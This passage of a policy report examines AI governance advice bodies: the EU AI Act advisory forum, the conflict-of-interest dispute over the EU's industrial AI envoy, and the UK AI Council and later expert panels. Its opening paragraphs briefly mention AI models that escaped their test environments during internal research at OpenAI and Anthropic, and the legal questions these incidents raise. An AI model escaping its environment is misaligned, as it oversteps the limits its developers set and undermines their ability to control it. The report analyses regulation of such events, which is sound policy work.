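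The Commission has taken a broader view of its powers. On 9 October, Virkkunen said that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The EU generally argues that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans (Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

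The exemption is easiest to justify when an experiment affects nobody outside the laboratory. These tests did affect outsiders, which is a good reason to want the law to apply. But if research lost its exemption whenever an experiment went wrong, developers could not know in advance which rules they had to follow.

The argument about risk assessment partly avoids this problem because it concerns what a company did before the test. Testing a model in an environment it could escape may be evidence that the developer had assessed the model's risks badly. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to assess loss of control when they signed the code of practice. That strengthens the case for asking how they did so, although a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to an activity it exempts.

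Panel members could help establish whether the companies' precautions were reasonable given what researchers knew at the time. They cannot settle what the exemption means, which is a legal question for the Commission and, if a company challenges its decision, the courts. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the AI Office could act on advice from the panel's planned work on loss of control only once a model was outside the exemption, even though both of these escapes happened during tests.

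By early December, the Commission had received replies from both companies and was assessing them. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. If the Commission finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT.

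## The AI Act advisory forum and its 174 members

The advisory forum brings together companies, campaign groups, universities and others with a stake in how the EU applies the AI Act. Its members are not expected to be neutral. The Act relies on balance among them, on the theory that no single interest will dominate the advice if enough different ones take part. OpenAI has a seat on the forum, but it cannot place an employee on the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies.

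### What the law asks of the forum

*Article 67* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, sets up the forum to provide technical expertise and advise the Commission and the AI Board. Members must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. They can also form sub-groups and invite outside experts to their meetings.

Members may prepare opinions, recommendations and other written contributions "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article does not mention opinions that the forum initiates itself, whereas the scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning without being asked. Officials therefore largely decide which questions the forum answers, although members can raise others at meetings or lobby the Commission separately.

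The Commission must consult the forum, among other stakeholders, when it prepares a request for European standards bodies to write standards under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). It must also consult the forum when it drafts common specifications, which are technical rules that it can adopt itself if suitable standards are missing. The Commission does not have to follow the forum's advice in either case.

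Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. They sit alongside the 174 appointed members (FRA, 2026), making 179 in total. The standards bodies know what a standard can achieve and how long it takes to write. But they also have their own interest, since common specifications could replace standards they deliver late or not at all.

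### How the Commission chose the members

The Commission opened applications for the forum on 17 July 2025 (MLex, *EU seeks AI experts for an advisory forum*, 2025) and closed them on 14 September, the same day it closed the call for the scientific panel. Article 67 took effect on 2 August (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 67*), while applications were still open, so the forum could not have started on time. The Commission announced the members of both bodies on 1 June 2026.

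The European Commission chose the 174 members from more than 700 applications, so roughly one applicant in four got a seat, compared with fewer than 6% for the panel. Members serve for two years. Article 67 says that this term "may be extended by up to no more than four years", which could mean six years in all, but the Commission allows only one renewal, so in practice the limit is four years.

The European Commission said it had also aimed for a balance of gender and geography, and for a mix of specialists in general-purpose models, AI literacy and the sectors the Act covers. Unlike the rules for the panel, Article 67 sets no national quota. Brejlová reports in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, published by the Czech news site Lupa.cz, that Czechia has two of the panel's 60 seats but only one of the forum's 174.

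Most members seem to sit for organisations. ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), a notice from a construction industry network, described the call as open to "experts from organisations with a proven track record" in AI. When Zuzanna Warso joined, Open Future (2026) announced her as its representative. Lukáš Benzl, who has the Czech seat, promised to speak for the members of the Czech Association for Artificial Intelligence and for the country's AI sector. Some other organisations announced the selection of a named person, so it is less clear whether the seat belongs to the person or the employer.

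### Who has the seats

Brejlová lists the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face among the members, along with IBM, Qualcomm, Bosch and Philips. The trade associations include DigitalEurope for the technology industry, BDI for German industry and ACEA for European carmakers. Research organisations such as Slovakia's Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies also have seats. Canada's National Research Council is an observer.

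The Commission did not break down the membership by category when it announced the appointments. The most specific count is in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation and forum member. ECNL counted 36 members representing organisations registered as non-profit, about 21% of the 174, and complained that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups focused on rights and the public interest.

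This does not prove that the Commission broke the law. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small and medium-sized companies and larger ones. It does not set percentages or reserve a share for campaign groups. Academics also count as stakeholders, and most would presumably fall on the non-commercial side. If balance means half the seats, that side needs 87, so universities and other non-commercial bodies would have to hold at least 51 of the 138 seats outside ECNL's count. A full breakdown of the members would show whether they do.

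Counting seats is also a rough measure of balance, because one interest can hold several. The European AI Forum, an association of national AI industry groups, is a member, and so are its German, Lithuanian and Czech affiliates, according to its *EAIF newsletter* (2026). The four have separate seats but probably similar views on many questions.

On the other hand, businesses often disagree with one another. A carmaker that builds a general-purpose model into its vehicles may want the model's developer to carry more of the legal duties, while the developer wants the opposite. Small companies may object to rules that large ones can afford. A commercial majority therefore threatens balance less on questions that divide industry than on those that unite it, such as whether to postpone or reduce companies' duties. ECNL has good reason to worry about its side's share of the seats when industry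 is united.

### The dispute over the delay

On 29 April 2026, more than seven months after applications closed, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, to complain that the forum still did not exist. ECNL (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC, the European Disability Forum and the European Public Service Union. They said they had asked the AI Office several times for a timetable but had not received enough information.

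The signatories called the forum the AI Act's only formal mechanism for gathering views from many kinds of stakeholder. Without it, they argued, the AI Office and the AI Board were settling important questions largely between themselves, including how to interpret the Act's prohibitions and which systems count as high-risk. Outsiders who wanted to contribute needed contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how its institutions work, and groups representing the people most affected by AI often have neither.

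They also pointed out that civil society groups and many academics have uncertain funding and need to know in advance when they will have to set aside staff. The Commission had left applicants waiting since September with no start date.

The delay left the forum little time to advise on the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission had tested the effects of the changes only in "Reality Checks" with a small group of mostly industry representatives. The forum first met on 19 June. Ten days later the Council, which represents the member states, formally adopted the package, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026*. The package postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into products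 until August 2028. It also banned AI systems designed to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

An earlier start might not have changed the outcome. The Commission would first have had to request an opinion, and the forum's many business members might well have supported a postponement. But members would have heard one another's arguments, and civil society groups would have had the same access as companies. In their letter, the signatories also valued the forum partly as a place for stakeholders to understand each other's positions.

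ECNL also listed guidelines on prohibited practices and high-risk systems among the work the forum had missed. This is only partly right for high-risk systems, because the Commission asked members for initial feedback on its draft guidance on them at the forum's first meeting.

The Commission announced the members less than five weeks after the letter. ECNL did not mention a written reply when it described these events in July. The letter may have hurried officials along, but the Commission had probably done most of the selection work by the end of April, since choosing 174 organisations takes time and it appointed the scientific panel on the same day it announced the forum's members.

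### Time, pay and declarations of interests

The Commission expects members to participate actively in plenary meetings and thematic sub-groups and to write opinions and other contributions on request. It has not said how many hours this will take. Two plenaries a year take little time, so the workload will depend mainly on the sub-groups.

Members receive no pay, according to ECTP. Travel has not been a large burden so far because the first meeting was online and members could join the second remotely. Staff time is a greater burden. A large AI developer can assign the work to a salaried policy team, but a small charity or start-up may have to take someone off other work, a problem the signatories of the April letter had already warned about. Large developers could therefore have more influence even if each group had the same number of seats.

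Article 67 does not require forum members to declare their interests, although members of the scientific panel must. The difference makes sense for a company or trade association, whose interest is obvious.

It makes less sense for academics. A professor who represents a university can count towards the non-commercial side of the forum even if an AI company pays for the professor's research. Without a declaration, other members might not know about the funding, and the forum could look more balanced than it is. The Commission could easily fix this by asking academic and civil society members to publish their main sources of funding.

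The Commission blurred this distinction when it said in its announcement that the forum would provide "independent technical expertise". Members are independent of the Commission, but many represent businesses that the AI Act regulates.

### The meetings in June and November 2026

At the meeting on 19 June, members discussed their working arrangements and priorities. The Commission presented the draft code of practice on AI-generated content and asked for comments on standards and the high-risk guidance. Members could have had little effect on the code, because the Commission published it the same month.

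The forum did not yet have co-chairs or rules of procedure. ECNL wrote in July that a lot would depend on the voting rules and on who sat in the working groups. It asked whether the forum would protect human rights or become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses", and whether the Commission would treat it as a formality. ECNL had sent the Commission recommendations for the rules on behalf of a group of human rights organisations and researchers.

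Members adopted their rules at the second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Commission said the rules gave the forum a clear framework for decisions, but it did not describe the voting system. That system matters most to minorities, because under a simple majority ECNL's 36 non-profits would need dozens of allies to block an opinion they opposed.

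Members also elected two co-chairs, one from each side of the commercial divide:

- Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents non-commercial views. She is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation that had signed the April letter.
- Catarina Santos Nunes represents commercial views. She is chief operating officer and chief compliance officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based predictive analytics.

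The arrangement gives non-commercial members half of the leadership, whatever their share of the seats. The commercial co-chair comes from a business that uses AI to analyse data for its customers, not from one of the large model developers. Both co-chairs will lead and represent the forum for two years, and members can re-elect them once. Their terms end in November 2028, about five months after the two-year terms of the forum's first members, so the Commission will have to renew their seats for them to complete their terms as co-chairs.

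Much of the November meeting consisted of briefings. AI Office staff reported on enforcement and on recent technical developments, including safety incidents and the automation of AI research. The heads of the AI Board and the scientific panel explained what their bodies do. Uuk reported that forum leaders met the AI Board two days later, which gave Lázaro Cabrera and Santos Nunes an early chance to follow up.

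The AI Office then presented possible subjects for the forum's advice. Members split into small groups to discuss either AI agents or AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. They also discussed the forum's future work, and each group reported its main conclusions to the full meeting. Small groups are almost unavoidable in a body this size, because if all 179 members spoke for two minutes each, a single round would last about six hours.

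A mixed membership is useful for discussing both AI companions and AI agents. Developers know how these systems work, while consumer, disability and children's organisations are more likely to hear from people the systems have harmed. Companions raise questions about emotional dependence that technical tests may not answer. With agents, it is hard to decide who is responsible when one company builds the model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it.

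By late November the forum had published no opinions, and the Commission had not announced any policy change in response to its advice. Members lacked the rules they needed to adopt a formal position for their first five months. Their influence so far has come from oral comments on drafts and possible subjects, so it is difficult to trace. The annual report should make their influence easier to trace, especially if it lists what the Commission asked for and what it did with the answers.

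### The High-Level Expert Group of 2018

The Commission had already mixed independent experts and interest groups in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which it set up in 2018 to propose ethics guidelines and recommend policy. Catelijne Muller, the president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, served on that group and now sits on the forum. She said the forum aims to continue the EU's practice of involving many disciplines and stakeholders in its work on AI (ALLAI, 2026).

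The table compares the forum with the terms in the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* for the earlier group.

| | High-Level Expert Group, as planned in 2018 | Advisory forum |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 30 members | 174 members and five permanent ones |
| Membership | Independent individuals, representatives of shared interests, and organisations | Mainly organisations and their representatives |
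| Leadership | Commission appoints a chair on the group's recommendation | Members elect two co-chairs |
| Meetings | Four to seven a year | At least two a year |
| Pay | None, but travel and subsistence covered | None |
| Declarations of interests | From independent individuals only | Not required by Article 67 |

The 2018 group was meant to reach its conclusions by consensus. If it had to vote, a simple majority decided, but members who voted against or abstained could attach their reasons to the published text. A similar right would help minorities on the forum, because readers could then see which interests supported an opinion and which did not.

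Like the forum, the group could act only at the Commission's request, and its conclusions did not bind the Commission. The Commission set out the group's tasks and deadlines in its 2018 call for applications, so applicants knew what they would have to produce: draft ethics guidelines by summer 2018, a final version at the beginning of 2019 and policy recommendations by summer 2019. The forum's members, by contrast, were still discussing possible subjects five months after they first met.

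## The European Commission's envoy for industrial AI

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe to the new post of Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence. He was chosen to advise the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on how industry should use AI, as an individual rather than as part of a panel or forum. Snabe is a Danish businessman who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, the German engineering group. The board appoints and oversees the company's managers but does not run the business day to day.

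### The appointment and its terms

Snabe's title is special envoy, but in law he is an unpaid special adviser for just under ten months, until 31 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*. He advises von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, and had to write a report with recommendations. The Commission did not say how many days the work would take.

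The mandate covers the "entire industrial AI ecosystem", with a focus on data centres, supercomputers and the supply of chips. It also includes large language models, cloud services and the use of AI in different industries. The Commission also wanted advice on keeping new technology and EU law consistent.

The Commission said it chose Snabe for experience its own staff did not have to the same extent. Snabe was co-chief executive of the software company SAP from 2010 to 2014 and has chaired the Siemens board since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* (2026). In its announcement, the Commission did not mention an open call or other candidates. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission was still working out the details of the role at the end of May.

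### The interests that critics named

On 10 June, four campaign groups (Corporate Europe Observatory, Transparency International EU, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby) asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), lists Snabe's ties to five organisations. The table sets their objections beside what the Commission had said about each tie.

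| Organisation | Snabe's tie | The campaigners' objection | The Commission's position in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Chair | Has a large stake in AI, lobbied to narrow the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on EU lobbying | No conflict; Snabe could stay |
| Google Cloud | Advisory board | Recent role could still influence him | Membership suspended |
| C3.ai, a US seller of AI software to businesses | Board seat and shares worth over $4 million | He kept the shares | Board seat suspended; shares not mentioned |
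| Bloom Energy | Board seat and shares | Supplies on-site power for data centres, which are in the envoy's mandate | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Temasek, an investment company | Board seat | Invests in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Siemens attracted the most attention because of the appointment's timing. Less than a month earlier, on 7 May, negotiators for the Council and Parliament had agreed on the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act. The deal moved AI in factory machinery out of the Act and into separate machinery rules, unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety. Germany had led the push for this exemption, and The Next Web listed Siemens among the companies that lobbied hardest to roll back the Act.

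Kim van Sparrentak, who led the Greens' work on the AI file in Parliament, objected that companies which had fought the rules "now get to decide how we are going to integrate AI" (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). This overstates the envoy's power, since special advisers do not make decisions. Snabe also could not have shaped the May deal as envoy, because he did not yet have the post.

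The decisions his advice could influence had not yet been made. The Commission announced the appointment alongside a package on technological sovereignty, which included a Cloud and AI Development Act, a second Chips Act and limits on US cloud providers' handling of sensitive government data. These measures could affect how many data centres Europe builds, who supplies their power and chips, and whether Google can compete for some public contracts.

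### The Commission's replies

The Commission said it had made a thorough assessment before the appointment and found no conflict of interest. Thomas Regnier, its spokesperson for digital policy, told Euronews that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that the adviser was there "for the other side", meaning innovation. The adviser's mandate also includes legislation, which weakens this answer.

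Another spokesperson, Balázs Ujvári, gave no details when asked about conflicts of interest on 4 June. The Commission said it had put "specific safeguards" in place, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Agence Europe described them as concerning the period after the mandate, when Snabe could return to working in industry. But Snabe had never left industry, and Cuomo (2026) reported in *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special envoy at Siemens as a problem* that he would only have to scale back his responsibilities at the company. The Commission's announcement did not include even that condition.

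Brando Benifei and 40 other centre-left members of the European Parliament sent the Commission a priority question. They asked which recusals would apply and whether the Commission would publish the mandate, the selection procedure, Snabe's declaration of interests and the full conflict assessment. They argued that one large company's interests were not the same as those of European industry as a whole, which includes small firms and start-ups.

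Von der Leyen had faced a similar dispute in 2024 over Markus Pieper, a member of her own party, whose appointment as envoy for small businesses collapsed after a backlash. That post was highly paid, while Snabe's is unpaid. But being unpaid does little to reduce a conflict of interest, because all of the adviser's income still comes from elsewhere.

### How the special adviser rules apply

The campaigners relied on two provisions. The Commission's 2007 rules on special advisers require the appointing commissioner to ensure that an adviser's duties do not conflict with any outside activities. The Staff Regulations, the EU's employment law for its officials, also apply to special advisers and bar them from dealing with a matter in which a personal interest, particularly a family or financial one, could impair their independence.

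On paper, the first provision allows no conflicts of interest at all, whereas the rules for ordinary expert groups let the Commission manage a conflict through restrictions. The scientific panel's bar on ties to AI providers is stricter still and would almost certainly exclude the chair of Siemens. Yet a special adviser has far more direct access to commissioners than most panel members do.

The second provision can work through recusal when a matter is narrow. If the Commission were considering a grant for a Siemens factory, Snabe could leave the discussion. Recusal works badly for a mandate this broad, because an envoy who stood aside from everything that could affect Siemens, C3.ai, Bloom Energy or Temasek's investments would have little left to advise on.

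For this reason, the campaigners argued that no safeguards could be enough. The Commission could answer that their standard would bar every serving executive from advising on industrial AI, because everyone in an industry benefits when that industry does well. That is a fair point about Siemens, whose interests are well known and shared by many other manufacturers.

That defence is weaker for the C3.ai shares. They give Snabe a personal financial interest in a company that sells the kind of software the envoy is supposed to promote, and suspending a board seat does not change their value to him. The holding is also hundreds of times larger than the €10,000 threshold at which applicants to the scientific panel must declare an investment. The Commission could have required Snabe to sell the shares or place them under independent management, but it announced neither.

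When The Next Web reported on the appointment in June, the Commission had not published its findings or its method, so outsiders could not check how officials had weighed any of this. The commissioners who wanted Snabe's advice were also responsible for ruling out a conflict of interest. The rules for expert groups have the same weakness, but here there was no competition that might have produced a candidate with fewer ties.

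### The Ombudsman's two cases

In 2015, the European Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who was a special adviser to von der Leyen's predecessor, Jean-Claude Juncker. In 2016, it opened a wider inquiry into how the Commission checked its roughly 40 special advisers for conflicts of interest, according to EUbusiness' *EU advisers under scrutiny* (2016). It was concerned that many of them had both outside interests and direct access to a commissioner. In 2021, Corporate Europe Observatory and two other groups complained about an adviser to the EU's foreign policy chief, which led to the Ombudsman's *Decision in case 724/2021/AMF*.

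The Ombudsman opened its first inquiry into Snabe's appointment on 10 September 2026. The campaigners had still not received an answer to their June letter, and the Ombudsman asked the Commission to send one, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The inquiry did not yet cover whether Snabe had a conflict of interest.

The campaigners treated the inquiry as support for their wider case. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) quoted Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, who said the appointment "undoubtedly violates" the Commission's ethics rules. That is more certain than the public evidence allows, because nobody outside the Commission had seen the assessment. But the Commission had left a detailed letter unanswered for three months, which made it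 harder to believe that it had a good answer.

A second case, dated 12 November, concerns whether the Commission complied with the Staff Regulations and its own rules on special advisers, according to the title of the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). Four civil society organisations brought the complaint. The Ombudsman lists a possible failure to deal properly with conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency as issues raised in the complaint, not as findings.

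The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend changes but cannot cancel an appointment. Snabe's term ends less than five months after the date of the second case, so a decision may come too late to affect it. The decision could still matter for the next special adviser, particularly if the Commission has to explain how it assesses shareholdings.

### The blueprint of November 2026

Snabe gave commissioners an early version of his advice in September. He told them to use AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models, according to *EU’s AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Politico.

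The full report was due in March 2027, but Snabe decided that AI was moving too fast to wait and presented von der Leyen with a "blueprint" of initial recommendations on 30 November 2026. In it, he warned that Europe had about 12 to 18 months to build momentum, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He considers Europe far behind in developing AI but thinks it can still lead in the responsible development and use of industrial AI. The headline of Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) makes his warning sound broader than it was, like a deadline for matching both countries in AI generally.

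The blueprint prioritises six sectors: health, transport, agriculture and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Snabe proposed ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps that should produce progress within 12 months, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The initiatives include AI for preventive healthcare, AI for precision farming, and responsible defence systems. Snabe also wants simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing.

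The most measurable goal is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. Other regions are also adding capacity, and even if the world total only doubled by then, Europe's capacity would have to grow more than sixfold.

Snabe also recommended a European chip design house, and European language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity. Recommending new models is slightly at odds with the advice from September, but the two are compatible if the models serve particular needs and do not have to compete with the best American and Chinese ones.

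### Who could benefit

Several recommendations would help companies like Siemens, which makes factory automation equipment and trains. Three of the six priority sectors are advanced manufacturing, robotics and transport. The recommendations also include simpler rules, which Siemens had lobbied for, although how much it would gain depends on which rules the Commission changes.

Snabe's other interests could benefit too. More data centres would give Bloom Energy more potential customers, and companies that adopt AI faster may buy software from C3.ai. Temasek's stake in Nvidia could gain from a large European order for chips, though a successful European design house might eventually compete with Nvidia. Google Cloud could gain or lose, since Europe would need more computing capacity but wants to depend less on American suppliers.

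None of this proves that Snabe's interests shaped the advice. The Commission wanted more computing infrastructure and faster adoption of AI before it appointed him, and an adviser with no investments might have chosen many of the same priorities. Snabe also consulted industry, policymakers, employers' organisations and trade unions. Better evidence of bias would be a recommendation that favoured Siemens over its competitors, or one that relieved manufacturers of duties in ways that harmed workers or consumers. The call for simpler rules comes closest to this and deserves the most scrutiny when the Commission turns it into proposals.

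The Good Lobby argued in *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026) that the appearance of independence is valuable in itself, so the campaigners' case does not depend on finding such a recommendation. Even if the blueprint's proposal to build more data centres is sound, it is easier to dismiss because its author sits on the board of a company that powers them.

Von der Leyen welcomed the document as "a clear blueprint to chart our course". The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) notes that it is not binding. The Commission committed only to reviewing the recommendations, and it opened a public survey on them. The week before, it had proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to increase investment in critical technologies. The fund fits Snabe's call for targeted financing, but the Commission has not credited him with the idea.

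The Commission labelled the blueprint "Part A", which suggests Snabe may deliver more before his term ends in March 2027. The 12-month steps run until about November 2027, so Commission officials and companies will have to complete them after he leaves.

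## The UK's AI Council and the expert panels that followed it

From 2019 to 2023, a standing committee of outside experts, the AI Council, advised the UK Government on AI policy as a whole. Ministers then closed it and have since relied on individual advisers and on panels for particular subjects, such as copyright or jobs. The council's terms of reference, minutes and main recommendations are public, so its influence is easier to judge than that of most UK advisers.

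### Who sat on the AI Council

The government promised the AI Council in the AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement with the industry worth nearly £1 billion. Under the council's terms of reference, the secretaries of state for business and for digital affairs invited the chair, who then joined them in inviting the members. The terms did not provide for an open call. The chair was Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of the technology events company CogX, according to the UK government's *AI Council* page.

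ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* reports that the digital secretary announced 21 other members in 2019. The minutes of the AI Council's first meeting, in September 2019, give each member's main affiliation. Of the 22 members including Goldstaub, eight came from companies such as DeepMind, Microsoft, Mastercard and Ocado, and eight from universities or research institutes. The other six came from organisations such as the BBC, the NHS Digital Academy and UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder.

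They all served in a "personal and voluntary capacity", so employees of DeepMind and Microsoft advised as individuals. The rules of the EU's scientific panel would have excluded those employees.

A term lasted up to three years, and members would normally serve no more than two terms. The government expected about two days' work a quarter, including a half-day meeting, and did not allow deputies. Meetings were often shorter than half a day. The first lasted three hours, but the AI Council's minutes record a one-hour online meeting in April 2022 and a two-hour one in September 2022. Attendance varied, with 12 of the 20 listed members taking part in April 2023.

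The terms required members to follow the Seven Principles of Public Life, which include declaring and resolving interests. Members could not use inside information for personal gain or use the council to promote their employers. But the terms had no declaration form, public register or recusal procedure. The published minutes attributed comments to individuals only when a conflict of interest needed recording.

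Such a procedure might have mattered in September 2021, when an official from the Intellectual Property Office described a coming consultation on the use of copyright material in machine learning and members gave their first views. The AI Council's minutes for that month show that Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind attended, and they record no declaration of interests. Everyone in the room knew where Ibrahim worked, so they would have learned little from a declaration. A public register would have been more useful for members' shareholdings and consultancies, which neither colleagues nor outsiders could easily see.

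### The AI Roadmap and the National AI Strategy

The AI Council's *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 is the best test of the council's influence. It made 16 recommendations and drew on more than 100 experts from outside the council. The council mainly asked for a national AI strategy, and the UK government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. The table compares the roadmap's main recommendations with that strategy.

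| The council's recommendation | The government's strategy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy for a decade and beyond | A ten-year strategy | Close |
| Larger, sustained public investment in AI | A new national research programme, with no budget in the list of actions | Partial |
| Make the Alan Turing Institute truly national, with assured long-term funding | The institute as the hub of a national network, with no funding guarantee among the actions | Partial |
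| A ten-year expansion of advanced training | Continued support for existing PhD, master's and fellowship schemes | Weak |
| Detailed tracking of diversity to guide investment | Continuation of existing schemes | Weak |
| AI literacy for everyone, with an online academy | Support for computing teachers and short courses for adults | Partial |
| Better access to data and leadership in governing it | A policy framework and consultations | Partial |
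| Public scrutiny of automated decisions | A study of algorithmic transparency, leading towards a standard for government | Partial |
| International leadership on standards | A pilot "AI Standards Hub" | Close |
| More funding and computing power for start-ups | Reviews of private funding and computing needs | Partial |
| Use of AI in health and defence | A separate strategy for each | Close |

The government addressed nearly all the subjects the council had raised but promised much less than the council had asked for. The council thought unmet demand justified five to ten times as many advanced training places, and wanted the expansion to last at least a decade. The government mostly continued what it was already doing. Of the 12 actions in the strategy's first part, which covers research, skills, data and finance, five were to consult, review, evaluate, consider or report on something.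 A spending review was approaching, which may explain why ministers avoided large new commitments.

Some of the AI Council's ideas may have started with officials, so even a close match between its advice and government policy doesn't prove that the advice led to the policy. The government had announced £250 million for an NHS AI laboratory in 2019, and the Ministry of Defence had announced its AI strategy in 2020, according to the council's minutes for May 2021. The Office for AI, the government unit that ran the council's secretariat, also worked on the national AI strategy.

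The work that followed the roadmap is better evidence. Members led round tables in spring 2021 and ran a survey with the Alan Turing Institute that drew over 400 responses. The government used the results in the strategy, citing, for example, the finding that 81% of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top AI talent in the UK. It also cited the roadmap's warning that growing AI companies struggled to raise later rounds of investment, and promised to evaluate the funding available to them.

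The council had less chance to influence the final text. Officials presented the strategy's aims and actions to members on 9 September 2021, 13 days before publication. The council probably contributed mainly by gathering evidence and helping to set the agenda, while ministers and officials decided how much to spend.

### Why ministers closed the council

The government promised in the strategy to "renew and strengthen" the council's role. The council held its last meeting 21 months later, on 21 June 2023.

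The UK government's *AI Council* (2023), a short notice from July, gives three reasons: members' terms were ending, technology had changed quickly, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted a wider group of advisers on several subjects, including AI. The first reason is weak, because members could serve a second term, ministers could have appointed new people, and those who joined in 2019 had already served for more than three years. The change of approach is a more convincing reason, and the government had hinted at it in March when it said it would review the council's role.

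At the last meeting, a DSIT official said that experts would in future advise on priority issues as needed, and that council members would be invited to take part. Members wanted the new arrangement to provide critical challenge, look ahead to new technologies and include people with different backgrounds and views, according to the AI Council's minutes for June 2023. The minutes record no objection to the closure.

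The government's attention had also moved to the most advanced models. In April 2023, officials told the council about the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million and was the forerunner of the AI Security Institute. Members supported the taskforce. They had already written to the science minister in December 2022, calling for an action plan on large language models. A Cambridge research page titled *AI Council* lists that letter, a briefing paper from April 2023 and a letter sent to the technology secretary that June.

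Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and a member throughout, was the most openly critical. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), she told peers in October 2023 that she no longer received official updates and could not say whether the UK had a functioning AI strategy. She feared that the focus on safety was diverting attention from skills, education and businesses' use of AI. She wanted a new council, possibly with different people, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire" on the whole strategy.

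Hall acknowledged her obvious interest in saying so, and also told the committee that useful research funding had continued. Her point about independence is still strong. Experts whom officials consult one at a time may give good answers, but they have no meeting where they can compare views and no shared platform for raising subjects that officials have missed. The council had such a platform and used it for its letter on language models.

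The advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that worked on the responsible use of data and AI, closed at about the same time. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and council member, was the board's interim chair, according to The Record. Former board members told Computer Weekly that the prime minister's office seemed to be focusing on existential risks. Within a few months, the government had lost two groups with a broad view of AI, while it was appointing advisers to the safety taskforce.

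### The working group on copyright

The panels that followed covered narrower subjects. Ministers set up a technical working group on copyright and AI after a public consultation on how developers may use creative work. It had 50 members, including rightsholders, academics and AI developers, and met in November and December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models*.

Kanishka Narayan told Parliament on 31 October 2025 that the UK government would bring together "a range of experts and stakeholders", but did not explain how it would choose them. In the same answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said the terms of reference would follow. The government published them on 15 December, according to its *Copyright and AI technical working group* (2025) page. By then the working group had held four sessions, so outsiders could not check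 its remit during most of its work.

Unlike the AI Council, the group consisted largely of organisations, and senior officials chaired its sessions. The UK government lists 16 attendees for the 2 December session on transparency. Eight represented the creative industries, the media or their workers, including Sony Music, the BBC and the union Bectu. Six were technology or telecoms organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The other two were the British Library and CREATe, a copyright research centre. The attendees discussed what AI developers might have to disclose about their training data without too heavy a burden.

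As with the EU's advisory forum, most members' interests are clear from the list of names, though the academics' are not. The group's effect on policy is hard to isolate because ministers also held three round tables and had the consultation responses to consider. DLA Piper noted that the government would reflect all these groups' views in its report on copyright and AI.

### The panel on AI and the future of work

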